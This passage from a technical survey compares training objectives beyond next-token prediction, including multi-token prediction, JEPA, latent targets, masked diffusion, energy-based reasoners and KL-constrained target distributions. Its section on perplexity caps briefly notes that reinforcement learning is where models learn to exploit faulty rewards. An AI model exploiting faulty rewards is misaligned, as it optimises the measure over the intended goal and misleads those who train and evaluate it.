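| Next-concept prediction | The average internal state over the next four tokens | Yes |
| Latent lookahead | Later tokens, from internal states fed back into the network | Yes |
| Joint-embedding prediction | The representation of a related input | No |
| Masked diffusion | Hidden tokens anywhere in the text | No |

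Multi-token prediction is the smallest step away. The usual version adds extra output layers, so that at each position t the model predicts the next k tokens from the text so far:

loss = − Σₜ Σⱼ log pⱼ( xₜ₊ⱼ | text up to t ), for j = 1 to k

Training a model to predict several tokens ahead encourages it to represent what comes later in the text. Developers can discard the extra layers used for these predictions after training, as DeepSeek does, and generate text normally.

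Using them to write several tokens at once is harder. Kirchenbauer, Hans and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction via Self-Distillation*, explain the difficulty with two training sentences, "The zookeeper fed the panda bamboo" and "The zookeeper fed the lion meat". After "The zookeeper fed the", the loss above is lowest when the model gives "panda" and "lion" even odds for the first word, and "bamboo" and "meat" even odds for the second. Sampling both words at the same time then produces "panda meat" or "lion bamboo" half the time, because the loss trains each position separately without accounting for how the words fit together.

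Their remedy is to train on the model's own proposals. The student proposes a span y′ made of its most likely token at each position. A teacher, which starts as the same pretrained model and still reads one token at a time, computes how likely that span is as a whole:

loss = − P_teacher( y′ | x ) · log P_student( y′ | x )

The formula as written has a trivial optimum, because a student that is certain of its own proposal has zero loss whatever the proposal is. In the main runs, the researchers used the teacher's top choice at each position as the target, so zero loss requires agreement with the teacher. The student then learns to produce text to which the teacher assigns the highest probability, rather than to match the data. It becomes more certain and its output less varied, which probably suits arithmetic better than fiction.

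The resulting models generate text more than three times as fast, and their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, drops by less than 5%. They keep predicted tokens only where the student is confident, so they still generate difficult passages one token at a time. This is good evidence that the objective can make an assistant faster, but not that it can make one more capable. The objective also includes a learned scorer, which is itself a next-token predictor.

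### Groups of words with one meaning

Next-token loss penalises "mom" when the text has "mother". Iyer, Somani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Tokens*, propose training on concepts, which they define as sets of interchangeable words. For each noun in a sentence they collect a set T of alternatives, either from the WordNet dictionary or by asking a language model, and maximise

(1 / |T|) · Σ log p( t | sentence ), summed over the words t in T

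The loss averages the logarithms of the probabilities of the words in T, so it depends on how probability is divided among them. Suppose T contains "mother", "mom" and "mommy", and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The loss is 1.61. If each word has a probability of one third, the loss falls to 1.10, its minimum. The objective therefore trains the model to use all three equally often, including "mommy" in a legal document, unless the set of alternatives already takes the context into account. A loss of −log Σ p( t | sentence ) would treat the words as one concept and leave the choice between them open, as the description suggests, because it depends only on the total probability of the set. Here it would be zero in both cases. Iyer and colleagues still optimise cross-entropy on the next word, with a target spread evenly over a list.

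The objective also depends on the quality of the synonym list. The paper's illustration lists "pie" and "cookie" as synonyms for "cake", and a model that learned to swap these words would get some facts wrong. The paper acknowledges that its extraction methods are imperfect.

Iyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on about 8,000 sentences from YouTube comments, scientific abstracts and newspaper abstracts, then fine-tuned it on seven classification benchmarks. They report that concept training was consistently better than next-token training, but their scores are more mixed, and the experiment is too small to show much either way. Judged by the best result from each side, the concept models lead on five benchmarks by 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, tie on hate speech detection, and lose on SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. This comparison favours the concept models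 because there are 32 of them and only 8 models with ordinary further training. Some scores also vary far more between training sets than between objectives. For example, one concept variant gets 84% on the GLUE language benchmark after training on YouTube comments and 34% after training on the combined data.

### Internal states and the problem of collapse

Other proposals train the model to predict internal states instead of tokens. At each position, every layer of a language model produces a long list of numbers, called a hidden or latent state, that represents the text so far. A latent objective compares one hidden state with another. This is appealing because a state can represent what a passage means without specifying the exact words.

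LeCun's version is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder f turns two related inputs, x and x′, into lists of numbers, and training makes the two agree. In the form that Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, analyse, the loss is

E[ ‖ f(x) − f(x′) ‖² ] + Ω(f)

The first term alone has a trivial optimum, called representation collapse, in which the encoder maps every input to the same constant. The error is then exactly zero, but the representation is useless. The second term, Ω, has to rule this out. One option is to require each component of the encoder's output to have mean zero and variance one over the data, and different components to be uncorrelated.

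For example, suppose two scenes each have a long and a short caption, captions of the same scene count as related, and f outputs a single number. A constant output has zero error but also zero variance, so the requirement excludes it. Giving +1 to long captions and −1 to short ones satisfies the requirement, but related captions then differ by 2 and the error is 4. Giving +1 to captions of the first scene and −1 to captions of the second also satisfies it, with zero error. The encoder therefore learns which scene a caption describes and ignores its length. What a JEPA learns depends heavily on which inputs its designers treat as related.

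Training can still collapse with the extra term. Balestriero and LeCun did 36 training runs with the term at their default weight and without gradient clipping, a common way to limit the size of each update. Three of the runs collapsed abruptly between epochs 20 and 60 of 200. Training also collapsed at every other weight they tried without clipping. Clipping prevented most but not all of the failures.

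Collapse produces a low prediction loss, so a low loss doesn't rule it out. Anyone training a model with such an objective can check for collapse by tracking how similar the states of unrelated inputs are and how many dimensions the states effectively use. If similarity rises while the number of dimensions falls, the representation is collapsing. Testing the model on a task that needs the representation provides a further check.

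In their main experiment, Balestriero and LeCun tested whether text and image models come to represent the world alike. They trained text encoders on descriptions of web images, with several descriptions per image, and treated descriptions of the same image as related. They then measured how much each item's ten nearest neighbours overlapped with those in DINOv2, a separate image encoder. The JEPA reached an overlap of 0.109 after 21.6 million samples. Next-token prediction on the same collection of text took 900 million samples to reach 0.111, or 42 times as many samples and 14 times as many tokens. With 900 million samples, a JEPA of 109 million parameters reached 0.184, compared with 0.154 for Qwen2.5-72B, a general language model hundreds of times larger.

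The difference is large and well controlled, but it concerns only one property. The JEPA is an encoder and cannot write answers. It also requires several descriptions of the same thing. These exist for images with captions, but are much harder to find for most of what an assistant has to know.

### Latent targets alongside next-token loss

Language models that have to produce text usually get a latent target as an extra term. *NITP*, short for next implicit token prediction, is the simplest case. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NITP*, argue that next-token loss constrains hidden states only in the few directions that affect the likely tokens. They found that the states became more and more alike during ordinary training. Their objective is

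loss = next-token loss + λ · ( 1 − cos( g(hₜ), zₜ₊₁ ) )

Here hₜ is the final hidden state at position t, g is a small extra network, and zₜ₊₁ is the state that an early layer of the same model produces one position later. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, so the model has to predict its own representation of the next word in context. Training treats z as fixed, so the model cannot reduce the loss by moving the target towards the prediction.

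Zhang and colleagues trained pairs of models from scratch on identical amounts of data. For models with 9 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for any token, the method raised the average score over 13 benchmarks from 40.3 to 42.9. It raised the score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, from 15.3% to 21.0%. The method needed about 2% more computation during training and none when the model is used. Results improved at all six model sizes they tried, though scores on some individual benchmarks fell slightly.

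A low latent loss does not guarantee a better model, as one variant of the method shows. This variant changed the target from the next position to the current one. The latent loss fell to 0.03, lower than in the successful version, but the average over five benchmarks dropped to 18.8, compared with 21.1 for plain next-token training and 23.6 for the full method. The network has already read the token at the current position, so it can match the target by carrying information forward without predicting anything. The next-token term kept the model working as a language model but did not prevent this trivial solution to the latent term.

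The Intern-NCP Team's *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest test of a latent target in a language model so far. In this method, called next-concept prediction, a "concept" is the average of the hidden states over four consecutive tokens and has nothing to do with lists of synonyms. Eight extra layers predict the next concept, and the model adds that prediction to the states from which it predicts tokens. The loss has three parts:

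loss = next-token loss + α · concept loss + β · codebook loss

The concept loss is the squared error between predicted and actual concepts. The codebook is a learned set of reference vectors, and the model can predict only weighted averages of them. The third term keeps these vectors close to the concepts that occur. If the network made all concepts identical, the concept loss would fall to zero, but the states would carry less information for predicting tokens, so the first term would rise.

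The team trained a model of 8.9 billion parameters on 5.73 trillion tokens and compared it with OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The new model matched OLMo's final loss after 51.3% of the tokens, and its average benchmark score was 2.45 points higher at the end of the first stage of training. After a second stage on selected data, the lead shrank to 0.59 points, and the new model was slightly worse at code.

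Some of that lead comes from size, because the new model has more parameters. The team also trained a standard model with the same number of parameters for the first 200 billion tokens. The concept model came close to that model's loss but didn't beat it, using 85% of the computation. It did beat a standard model that used the same amount of computation. The team also added the parts one at a time. The extra layers lowered the loss, new connections between layers lowered it further, and the concept loss lowered it again. The change of objective therefore accounts for only part of the gain.

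Latent lookahead uses internal states but keeps real tokens as the targets. *Thinking into the Future* (Noci, Bachmann and colleagues, 2026) has the model pause at chosen points and feed its hidden state back in, as if it were another token, τ times before writing anything. The loss is next-token loss plus the cross-entropy of predicting the next τ real tokens from the τ internal states. Collapse to a constant state is not a danger, because the targets are fixed text and a constant state would predict them badly. The internal states can also influence one another in both directions, so a later one can correct an earlier one before the model writes a token.

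The method helps where the first move depends on later ones. A two-layer model trained from scratch with it solved 35.5% of standard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 12.5% for next-token training. On 4×4 puzzles, the method raised accuracy from 78.0% to 93.5%. An ordinary model with 32 layers reached only 80.0% on these, and adding blank tokens for extra computation brought 86.0%, so extra computation alone does not explain the gain. But these are tiny models on narrow tasks. Adding lookahead to pretrained models of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters gave mixed results on mathematics and logic, roughly equal to ordinary fine-tuning. Each training step also takes τ passes through the network in sequence, which would require a lot of computation at scale.

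### Next-token loss as a joint-embedding objective

All this suggests a sharp contrast between predicting tokens and predicting representations. In October 2026 Balestriero and LeCun showed that the contrast is weaker than it looks. A language model computes a state h(c) for the text so far, c, and holds a learned vector w for every token in its vocabulary. It scores each token by the inner product of the two, which is large when they point the same way. If y is the actual next token, the loss is

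−⟨h(c), w_y⟩ + log Σᵥ exp⟨h(c), wᵥ⟩

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The first term pulls the state of the text towards the vector of the token that followed it, as the prediction term of a JEPA does. The second term grows when the state is close to many token vectors at once, and it prevents collapse. If every token had the same vector, the model would give them all equal probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 the loss would be 11.5, far above what a working model gets.

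Next-token prediction matches the basic JEPA in form, but it uses two encoders, one for text and one for single tokens, instead of one, and its solution is less tightly determined. Standard training therefore already predicts in latent space in a limited way, with a built-in defence against collapse, so a proposal to "predict in latent space" needs to be justified by what it does differently. The important differences are which pairs count as related and how rich the target is. A JEPA for captions pairs two descriptions of one scene, while a language model pairs a text with its own continuation, which shares the author's wording and style as well as the subject. Balestriero and LeCun think this is why language models need so much data to align with vision, though they present this as an interpretation, not a proof.

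### Masked diffusion

Masked diffusion gives up the left-to-right order. Training picks a number t between 0 and 1, hides each token with probability t, and has the model restore the hidden tokens from the visible ones. To write, the model starts with everything hidden and fills in the text over several steps. In a common form, the loss satisfies

−log p(x) ≤ E[ (1/t) · Σ −log p( xᵢ | visible tokens ) ], summed over the hidden positions i

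The left side is the next-token training loss, summed over the document. The right side is an upper bound on that loss, so lowering it also raises the likelihood of the data. Dividing by t compensates for the larger number of hidden tokens when t is high. The bound is looser the more the model's probability for a text depends on the order in which it fills in the words. A perfect model would give the same probability in every order, and the two sides would be equal.

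In the zookeeper sentences, when both the animal and the food are hidden, the best prediction gives even odds for each, a loss of 0.69 per word. When one is visible, the other is certain and its loss is zero. Averaging over t with the weight 1/t gives exactly 0.69, which is also the loss of an ideal next-token model on the same two words. So the two objectives have the same ideal solution here, and masked diffusion copies the errors in its data as faithfully as next-token prediction does. The model again produces mismatched meals if it fills in both words in the same step. Using more steps prevents this but slows generation.

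The advantage is that the model can choose the order in which it fills in an answer. A Sudoku player fills in whichever cell is already determined, while a left-to-right model has to start at the top-left corner even if that cell is the hardest. Noci and colleagues cite earlier work in which diffusion models made large gains on Sudoku. Left-to-right prediction is weakest on puzzles of this kind, so these gains are little evidence of how diffusion models would perform on ordinary assistant work.

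### The pretraining-loss figures of November 2026

If next-token prediction were reaching its limits, its loss should be levelling off at the leading developers. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports log-perplexity (average cross-entropy) for the company's models before any later training. The test text is a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. According to a summary by overfeed.news, *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the figure was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 was the first to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

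OpenAI's figures cover 13 models, and the evaluation group METR fitted a trend to the data, leaving out an internal OpenAI model. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the data as confirmation that pretraining is still improving. This seems clear, at least for code at one company. But the curve measures how well a model predicts tokens, however it was trained. A model trained with an added latent term would appear on it in the same way, so the curve does not show that plain next-token training produced the acceleration.

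Pachocki wants developers to adopt perplexity as a shared measure of capability and to base safety standards on it, including any agreement to slow down. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's perplexity figures and objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that relying on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning.

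Good evidence supports the first objection. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity. Their scores on a general capability index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If that held everywhere, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress, though Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading closed models. The experiments on latent objectives also support the objection. Zhang and colleagues improved benchmark scores without changing cross-entropy on held-out text. In the second stage of the Intern-NCP Team's training, loss fell across three successive configurations, but benchmark scores fell too, perhaps because the training data no longer resembled the tests.

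A developer subject to a cap could also plausibly game it by leaving text like the test set out of its training data, so that the model looked weaker than it was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR staff member Tenobrus, who doubts that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but considers it much better than computing power alone, because efficiency gains drive so much of the progress. Kaplan's third objection concerns how developers would respond to a cap. Capping pretraining loss leaves reinforcement learning unrestricted, and that is the stage at which models learn to exploit faulty rewards.

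## Searching for answers that satisfy constraints with a learned energy

A language model that writes a Sudoku grid from left to right can try out several grids in its reasoning, but it cannot go back and change a digit as a person would after finding two 7s in the same row. Some researchers conclude that reasoning should instead work as constraint satisfaction, where a system scores a whole candidate answer and revises it until the score indicates that it meets every constraint. The company Logical Intelligence, which builds such a system, argues in *What Sudoku Reveals About AI Reasoning Architectures* (2026) that chip design, industrial control and power grids all pose problems of this kind.

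### Energy and descent

An energy function E(x, y) takes a problem x and a complete candidate answer y and returns one number, which is low when the answer fits the problem. Solving the problem means finding the answer with the lowest energy. If a program represents the answer as continuous numbers, it can search by gradient descent, repeating the step

y ← y − α · ∇E(x, y)

where α is the step size. The gradient here is with respect to the answer, and the network's weights stay fixed during the search.

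Suppose two cells must hold a 1 and a 2, in either order. Let p be the probability that the first cell holds the 1, and q the same for the second cell. One possible energy is the probability that the two cells clash:

E = p·q + (1 − p)·(1 − q)

At p = 0.6 and q = 0.3, the energy is 0.46. The slope is 2q − 1 = −0.4 for p and 2p − 1 = 0.2 for q, so a step with α = 0.5 leads to p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, where the energy is 0.32. Another step, with values limited to between 0 and 1, reaches p = 1 and q = 0, a valid answer with zero energy. But a search that starts at p = q = 0.5 never moves, because both slopes are zero there, even though the energy is 0.5. Because a search can stop without finding a solution, these systems usually add noise or try several random starts.

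### Energies written from the rules

Like the formula above, the energy in *Energy-guided Recursive Model* (Zhao and Tang, 2026) contains the puzzle's rules, in this case for full Sudoku grids. The energy is low when a candidate gives high probability to valid arrangements of digits in every row, column and box. An existing network proposes 128 grids for each puzzle, and the energy picks one without further training. On 2,048 puzzles, it picked a correct grid whenever the proposals included one, which was 98.83% of the time. Picking by the network's own confidence solved 98.58%. The written rules helped more on a mixed set of 301 pencil puzzles, where they solved 88.0%, compared with 83.4% for the best of the network's own scores.

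When the written rules are complete, any answer that follows them all is correct, so the search has no learned proxy to exploit. However, someone has to write an energy function for each kind of problem.

Oarga and Du (2025), in *Generalizable Reasoning through Compositional Energy Minimization*, learn part of the energy. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another. They trained a network on the rows of a single valid board to learn what a valid line looks like. They then specified which squares form each row, column and diagonal, and added up the network's energy over all of these lines. Of 100 boards sampled this way, 97 were valid, compared with 41 for the best earlier method they tried.

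### Energy-Based Reasoners

The strongest results for a fully learned energy come from Chen, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Reasoners*, published in November. Their system solves a puzzle in five steps:

1. It starts from a random latent state z, which is a list of numbers for each cell of the puzzle.
2. A small transformer reads the puzzle and the state and outputs a single energy, E(z; x).
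3. The system adds a little noise to the state, moves it down the energy gradient, and rescales it to keep it from growing without limit.
4. After each block of 21 such steps it checks the gradient. It stops if the gradient is close to zero, or after a fixed number of blocks.
5. A simple readout layer turns the final state into digits. If the system has run several times from different random starts, it keeps the answer with the lowest energy.

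Training runs the same kind of search and minimises

loss = Σ wₜ · cross-entropy( digits decoded from zₜ, stored solution ) + λ · convergence loss

where the sum covers the last seven states of each block, with more weight on later ones. Training changes the energy function until following its slope leads to the right digits.

The convergence loss trains the search to settle only on correct answers. Let r be the average relative change in the state per step. Training treats σ( (δ − r) / κ ), which is close to 1 when the state has settled, as the predicted probability that the answer is correct. With the Sudoku settings, δ = 0.25 and κ = 0.05, this probability is 0.95 for a state that changes by 10% per step and 0.05 for one that changes by 40%. At 10%, the loss is 0.05 if the answer is correct and 3.0 if it is wrong. On its own, a search that never settles and always gives wrong answers would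 minimize this loss, but the cross-entropy term prevents that.

Chen and colleagues tested the method on four tasks, including finding a shortest path through a 30×30 maze (Maze-Hard), completing a partly filled board (N-Queens), and giving each point in a graph one of three colours so that no two connected points match (graph colouring).

| Task | Parameters | One run | Several runs |
|---|---|---|---|
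| Sudoku-Extreme | 1.8 million | 99.4% solved | 99.9% solved, lowest energy of 5 |
| Maze-Hard | 1.8 million | 87.4% solved | 88.3% solved, lowest energy of 5 |
| N-Queens, 8×8 and 10×10 | 7.1 million | 100% and 99.5% valid | 98.1% and 92.0% of the distinct solutions that 20 runs could find |
| Graph colouring, 8 and 10 points | 7.1 million | no conflicts | 89.0% and 85.3% of the distinct solutions that 20 runs could find |

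On Sudoku, the next-best model, EqR, solves 99.8% of puzzles by choosing among 128 runs, which takes about 210 trillion arithmetic operations per puzzle. The new system needs 0.61 trillion for eight runs, 345 times fewer. Using fewer runs accounts for a factor of 16, stopping early for about 11, and otherwise using less computation per run for the remaining factor of 2.

That ratio applies to EqR's most compute-intensive setting, which it needs for the last few percentage points of accuracy. Looped Flows, a recurrent network without an energy, solves 97.9% of puzzles in one run and 99.3% with five, so high accuracy on Sudoku does not require an energy. Descent still matters in the energy-based model. When Chen and colleagues replaced it with a directly learned update and kept the other settings, accuracy in one run fell from 99.0% to 60.1%.

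### The rules never enter the loss

The network learns to reproduce stored solutions with a cross-entropy loss, as in next-token prediction, but applied to all cells at once. Training never checks whether a row contains two 7s. The loss also doesn't set the absolute level of the energy, because adding a constant to the energy leaves every gradient unchanged. Correct answers ended up with lower energy than wrong ones, but the formula doesn't guarantee this.

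An answer can satisfy a puzzle's rules without matching the stored solution. Many mazes have several equally short paths, but the dataset stores only one and the benchmark marks the others wrong. When Chen and colleagues accepted any shortest path, accuracy in one run rose from 87.4% to 94.1%. On the smaller N-Queens boards, training against one stored solution at a time gave 72% valid answers. Comparing each attempt with the nearest known solution raised this to 100%, or to 91% when at most two solutions per board were known.

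The method still uses some knowledge of the rules indirectly. The Sudoku training set consists of 1,000 puzzles, each altered in 1,000 ways that the designers knew would keep it valid. For mazes, the energy is a sum over cells, and an early version learned to give path cells negative values, so long detours could have lower energy than short paths. The researchers then changed the formula to rule out negative values.

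### When low energy does not mean a right answer

*Reasoning as Energy Minimization over Structured Latent Trajectories* (Johansson, 2026) trains its model differently and reports a much worse result. An encoder and a decoder learn from correct answers, while the energy learns separately to give reference paths through the latent space lower scores than disturbed ones. On arithmetic expressions, the correlation between the final energy and the size of the error was only 0.073.

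The search made answers worse on logic formulas, where the task is to choose true or false for each variable so that every clause (a condition such as "A or B or not C") holds. Decoding the encoder's output directly satisfied about 95% of clauses. The search lowered the energy, but the share of clauses satisfied fell to about 56%. That is worse than guessing, since random choices satisfy 87.5% of clauses with three different variables.

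Johansson's main explanation is that the decoder was never trained on the kind of states the search reached. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by training their readout on states from the search itself. Johansson proposes a similar change but gives no results for it. Johansson's networks were also small and simple, and could barely do the arithmetic even without search, so the result is weak evidence of how well a better-trained energy would work.

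Falling energy may not mean that an answer is getting better. Developers can test a learned energy by plotting it against correctness on new problems, and by comparing the lowest-energy answer with a random candidate and with the best candidate available. On Sudoku, Chen and colleagues found that choosing the lowest-energy answer worked almost as well as always choosing the best candidate.

### Kona and the language models

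Logical Intelligence ran a public demonstration in early 2026 that compared its energy-based model, Kona, with general language models on hard Sudoku puzzles. After about a week, Kona had solved 96.2%, taking 0.3 seconds on average, while the language models together had solved 2%. The best of them, GPT-5.2, had solved 6.9%. The company attributes the language models' low scores to writing one token at a time, a limit it says more computation cannot remove.

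This is the company's own test, and it does not support so broad a conclusion. Logical Intelligence turned off code execution because the language models could otherwise have written a program to solve the puzzles by brute force. An assistant with its usual tools would do much better than these figures suggest. The test also had a time limit, so it could not show what more computation would achieve. Newer models have replaced the ones it included.

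Kona had also learned Sudoku, while the models it was compared with had no special training on it. The company says Kona learned the constraints without seeing solved puzzles, but its post does not give the training loss. A fair comparison of the two designs would require training both on the same puzzles.

### Energy inside language models

*Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers* (Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to text. For each next token, the model starts with a random guess at the probabilities of all possible tokens, computes the energy of that guess given the text so far, and adjusts the guess by gradient descent to lower the energy. The training loss is ordinary next-token cross-entropy. The model therefore searches for each token's probabilities separately and never scores a whole answer.

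Their models were small, but improved up to 35% faster with scale than standard transformers. Using extra computation during prediction lowered perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, by as much as 29% on unfamiliar text. A standard transformer could not use extra computation on a single token. However, the method took about ten times as much computation as a standard transformer to reach the same perplexity, according to *Transformers Energized*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI.

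Evidence is mixed on whether the learned energy can pick good predictions. Gladstone and colleagues found that choosing the lowest-energy prediction out of five reduced perplexity by 10% to 14% in their longest-trained models. Zhao and Tang tested the same type of model but chose among eight whole sequences of predictions. This reduced perplexity by only 0.02%, compared with 0.09% from averaging all eight.

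*OpenEBFM* (Pu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest general language model of this kind so far, with 1.03 billion parameters. The model takes one descent step on a latent state before predicting each token, and is again trained with next-token loss. After training on one of three web collections, it averaged 44.7% on 19 question-answering tasks, compared with 39.8% for a standard model with the same number of layers. But the researchers matched the models by the amount of training text, not by computation, and descent adds computation to each training step. They leave scoring whole blocks of text to future work.

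### The link to next-token prediction and reward models

*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025), a survey, describes energy-based models as a fundamental departure from generating text token by token. In terms of what the two kinds of model can express, they are much closer than that. Any energy over a finite set of answers defines a probability for each one:

P(y | x) = exp( −E(x, y) ) / Z(x)

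where Z(x) is the sum of exp( −E ) over all possible answers. For answers of ten tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, that sum has 10⁵⁰ terms. A next-token model needs only ten sums of 100,000 terms each. Miranda (2026), in *Why Energy-Based Models?*, compares this to paying the same debt in instalments.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that each kind of model has an exact counterpart of the other kind. Let r(s, t) be the amount that adding token t to the text s contributes to the negative energy. The matching next-token model gives t the score

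q(s, t) = r(s, t) + log Σᵤ exp q(s + t, u)

where the sum runs over every token u that could come next. Applied repeatedly, the second term takes account of all possible continuations. Suppose the answers AA, AB and BA have equally low energy, and BB has a very high one. The energy model gives each good answer a probability of one third. The next-token model has to start with A two thirds of the time, because two of the three good answers begin with A.

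A next-token model can therefore plan ahead in principle, but its first token has to account for everything that could follow. The models in Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task failed to learn this. Computing the first token's score from an energy takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the answer, while computing an energy from the model's token scores takes little computation.

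Blondel and colleagues also prove that the two kinds of model have the same lowest possible training loss on the same data. In experiments with tiny models, the two losses fell along nearly the same curve. The proof assumes that the networks can represent any function and that training finds the minimum. In real networks, one form may well be easier to learn than the other, and the researchers leave that question open.

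Reward models have an even more direct link to energy. The best policy under penalised reward, π_ref · exp( r/β ) / Z, is an energy-based model with

E(x, y) = −log π_ref(y | x) − r(x, y) / β

Reinforcement learning from human feedback thus already trains a token-by-token model to approximate an energy-based model of whole answers. An energy learned from people's judgements is a reward model with the sign reversed.

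### Requests with no agreed set of valid answers

The clear successes all come from problems where the designers knew which answers were valid. A request for a letter of condolence has too many good answers to list. Training against one stored letter would count the others as wrong, just as the maze benchmark counts other equally short paths as wrong. Zhao and Tang acknowledge that when the rules of a task are unknown, their method needs some way to infer them. Human judgements could take the place of known rules, but descent might then find answers that exploit errors in the learned energy. Chen and colleagues' training can correct such errors only because it compares each result with a known solution.

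The approach suits an assistant best when a user can state all the requirements, as with a timetable or a seating plan. The assistant could translate the request into constraints and pass them to a solver, learned or conventional. The main risk is a mistake in the translation. If the assistant leaves out the rule that two guests must not sit together, the solver can return a plan that has zero energy but seats them together. Requirements about how often a model does something need a different method.

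## Meeting stated constraints with the least change to the model

Many different models could meet a requirement that half of their answers cite a source, including one that picks at random between two stock replies. A designer needs some way of choosing among them, and a natural choice is the one closest to the reference model, which already writes fluent and mostly sensible text:

minimise over p:  KL( p ‖ π_ref )  subject to  E_p[ φ(y) ] = m

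The feature φ(y) is 1 if response y cites a source and 0 otherwise, and m is the fraction of responses the designer wants to cite one. Setting m = 1 gives a pointwise constraint, which every response must meet, while m = 0.5 gives a distributional constraint, which applies to the overall rate of citation. The objective is to meet the constraints while changing the reference model as little as possible. Leaving the model unchanged is optimal only if it already meets the constraints, so this trivial solution does no harm.

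### Deriving the solution

For a single prompt, the method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a price λ to the constraint and another price, ν, to the condition that the probabilities sum to one. At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each p(y) is zero:

log( p(y) / π_ref(y) ) + 1 − λ·φ(y) − ν = 0

Solving for p(y) and collecting the constants into Z gives

p(y) = π_ref(y) · exp( λ·φ(y) ) / Z

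The multiplier λ is the value that makes the rate equal m. With several constraints, the exponent is a sum of features, each weighted by its own multiplier.

A short calculation confirms that this is the minimum. Let c be any other distribution that meets the constraint. The difference KL(c ‖ π_ref) − KL(c ‖ p) is the average of log( p/π_ref ) under c, which equals λm − log Z. That number is the same for every distribution that meets the constraint, including p itself, so

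KL( c ‖ π_ref ) = KL( c ‖ p ) + KL( p ‖ π_ref )

Every alternative therefore costs more than p, by exactly its own divergence from p.

The designer has to decide whether the rate applies on average over all prompts or to each prompt separately. If it applies on average, one λ is enough. If it applies to each prompt, each needs its own λ, and the model must cite a source in half of its replies even to prompts that don't call for one, such as "hello".

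### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses, to which the reference model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Only the last two cite a source, so the model cites one 20% of the time. To raise this to 50%, the last two responses must have the same total weight as the first two, so 0.2 · exp(λ) = 0.8 and λ = ln 4, or about 1.386. Multiplying the last two probabilities by 4 and then dividing all four by 1.6 gives the second row of the table.

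| Citation rate | λ | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 (cites) | Response 4 (cites) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (reference) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.386 | 0.3125 | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.223 |
| 90% | 3.584 | 0.0625 | 0.0375 | 0.675 | 0.225 | 1.146 |
| 100% | infinite | 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.609 |

The divergences are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. In every row, the third response remains three times as likely as the fourth. A model that reached 50% by giving the third response half the time and never giving the fourth would have a divergence of 0.367 nats, 0.144 more than necessary. No finite λ produces a rate of 100%, so the solution for that rate is the limit, which removes the responses without a source and rescales the probabilities of the rest.

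For a feature that is either 0 or 1, Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives general formulas. If the reference model has the feature at rate a, then

λ = ln( m / (1 − m) ) + ln( (1 − a) / a )

KL divergence = m · ln( m/a ) + (1 − m) · ln( (1 − m) / (1 − a) )

The divergence can't exceed −ln a, which is 1.609 when a is 0.2. Experiments are needed to determine whether a small divergence also preserves a model's abilities.

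### The same optimum as penalised reward

This solution is identical to the optimum of penalised reward, π_ref · exp( r/β ) / Z, when φ is the reward and β = 1/λ. In the example, the 50% row is the exact optimum for reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for citing a source and a penalty strength of 1/ln 4, about 0.721. The penalised reward there is 0.5 − 0.721 × 0.223 = 0.339, compared with 0.2 for the reference model and −0.161 for a model that always cites.

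So meeting constraints while changing the model as little as possible leads to the same policies as the standard objective with a suitable reward. The two approaches still differ in which number the designer chooses and, in some versions, in how training approaches the optimum.

A target rate is easier to interpret than a penalty strength β. Dymetman calculates that a rate of 90% requires β = 0.23 if the reference model starts at 10%, β = 0.45 if it starts at 50%, and an infinitely strong penalty if it is already at 90%. With β fixed at 0.721, the citation rate is 17% if the reference model starts at 5% and 86% if it starts at 60%. A designer who cares about the rate should therefore specify it directly, though this requires estimating how often the reference model's outputs have the feature.

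*Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024) recommends separating the choice of a target distribution from the training of a model to approximate it. Penalised reinforcement learning combines the two.

### Training a model to match the target

The formula gives the relative probabilities of whole responses, but not a way to generate them token by token. One solution is rejection sampling, which draws whole responses from the reference model and discards some of them. In the example, a program could keep every response with a source and a random quarter of the others. The kept responses follow the 50% distribution exactly, and each takes 2.5 draws on average. But if the reference model meets a pointwise constraint only once in 10,000 responses, each usable response takes an average of 10,000 draws.

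Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, introduced this objective for controlling language models, together with a procedure for training one to match the target:

1. Sample many texts from the reference model and compute their features.
2. Weight each text by exp( λ·φ ) and adjust the multipliers until the weighted averages match the desired rates.
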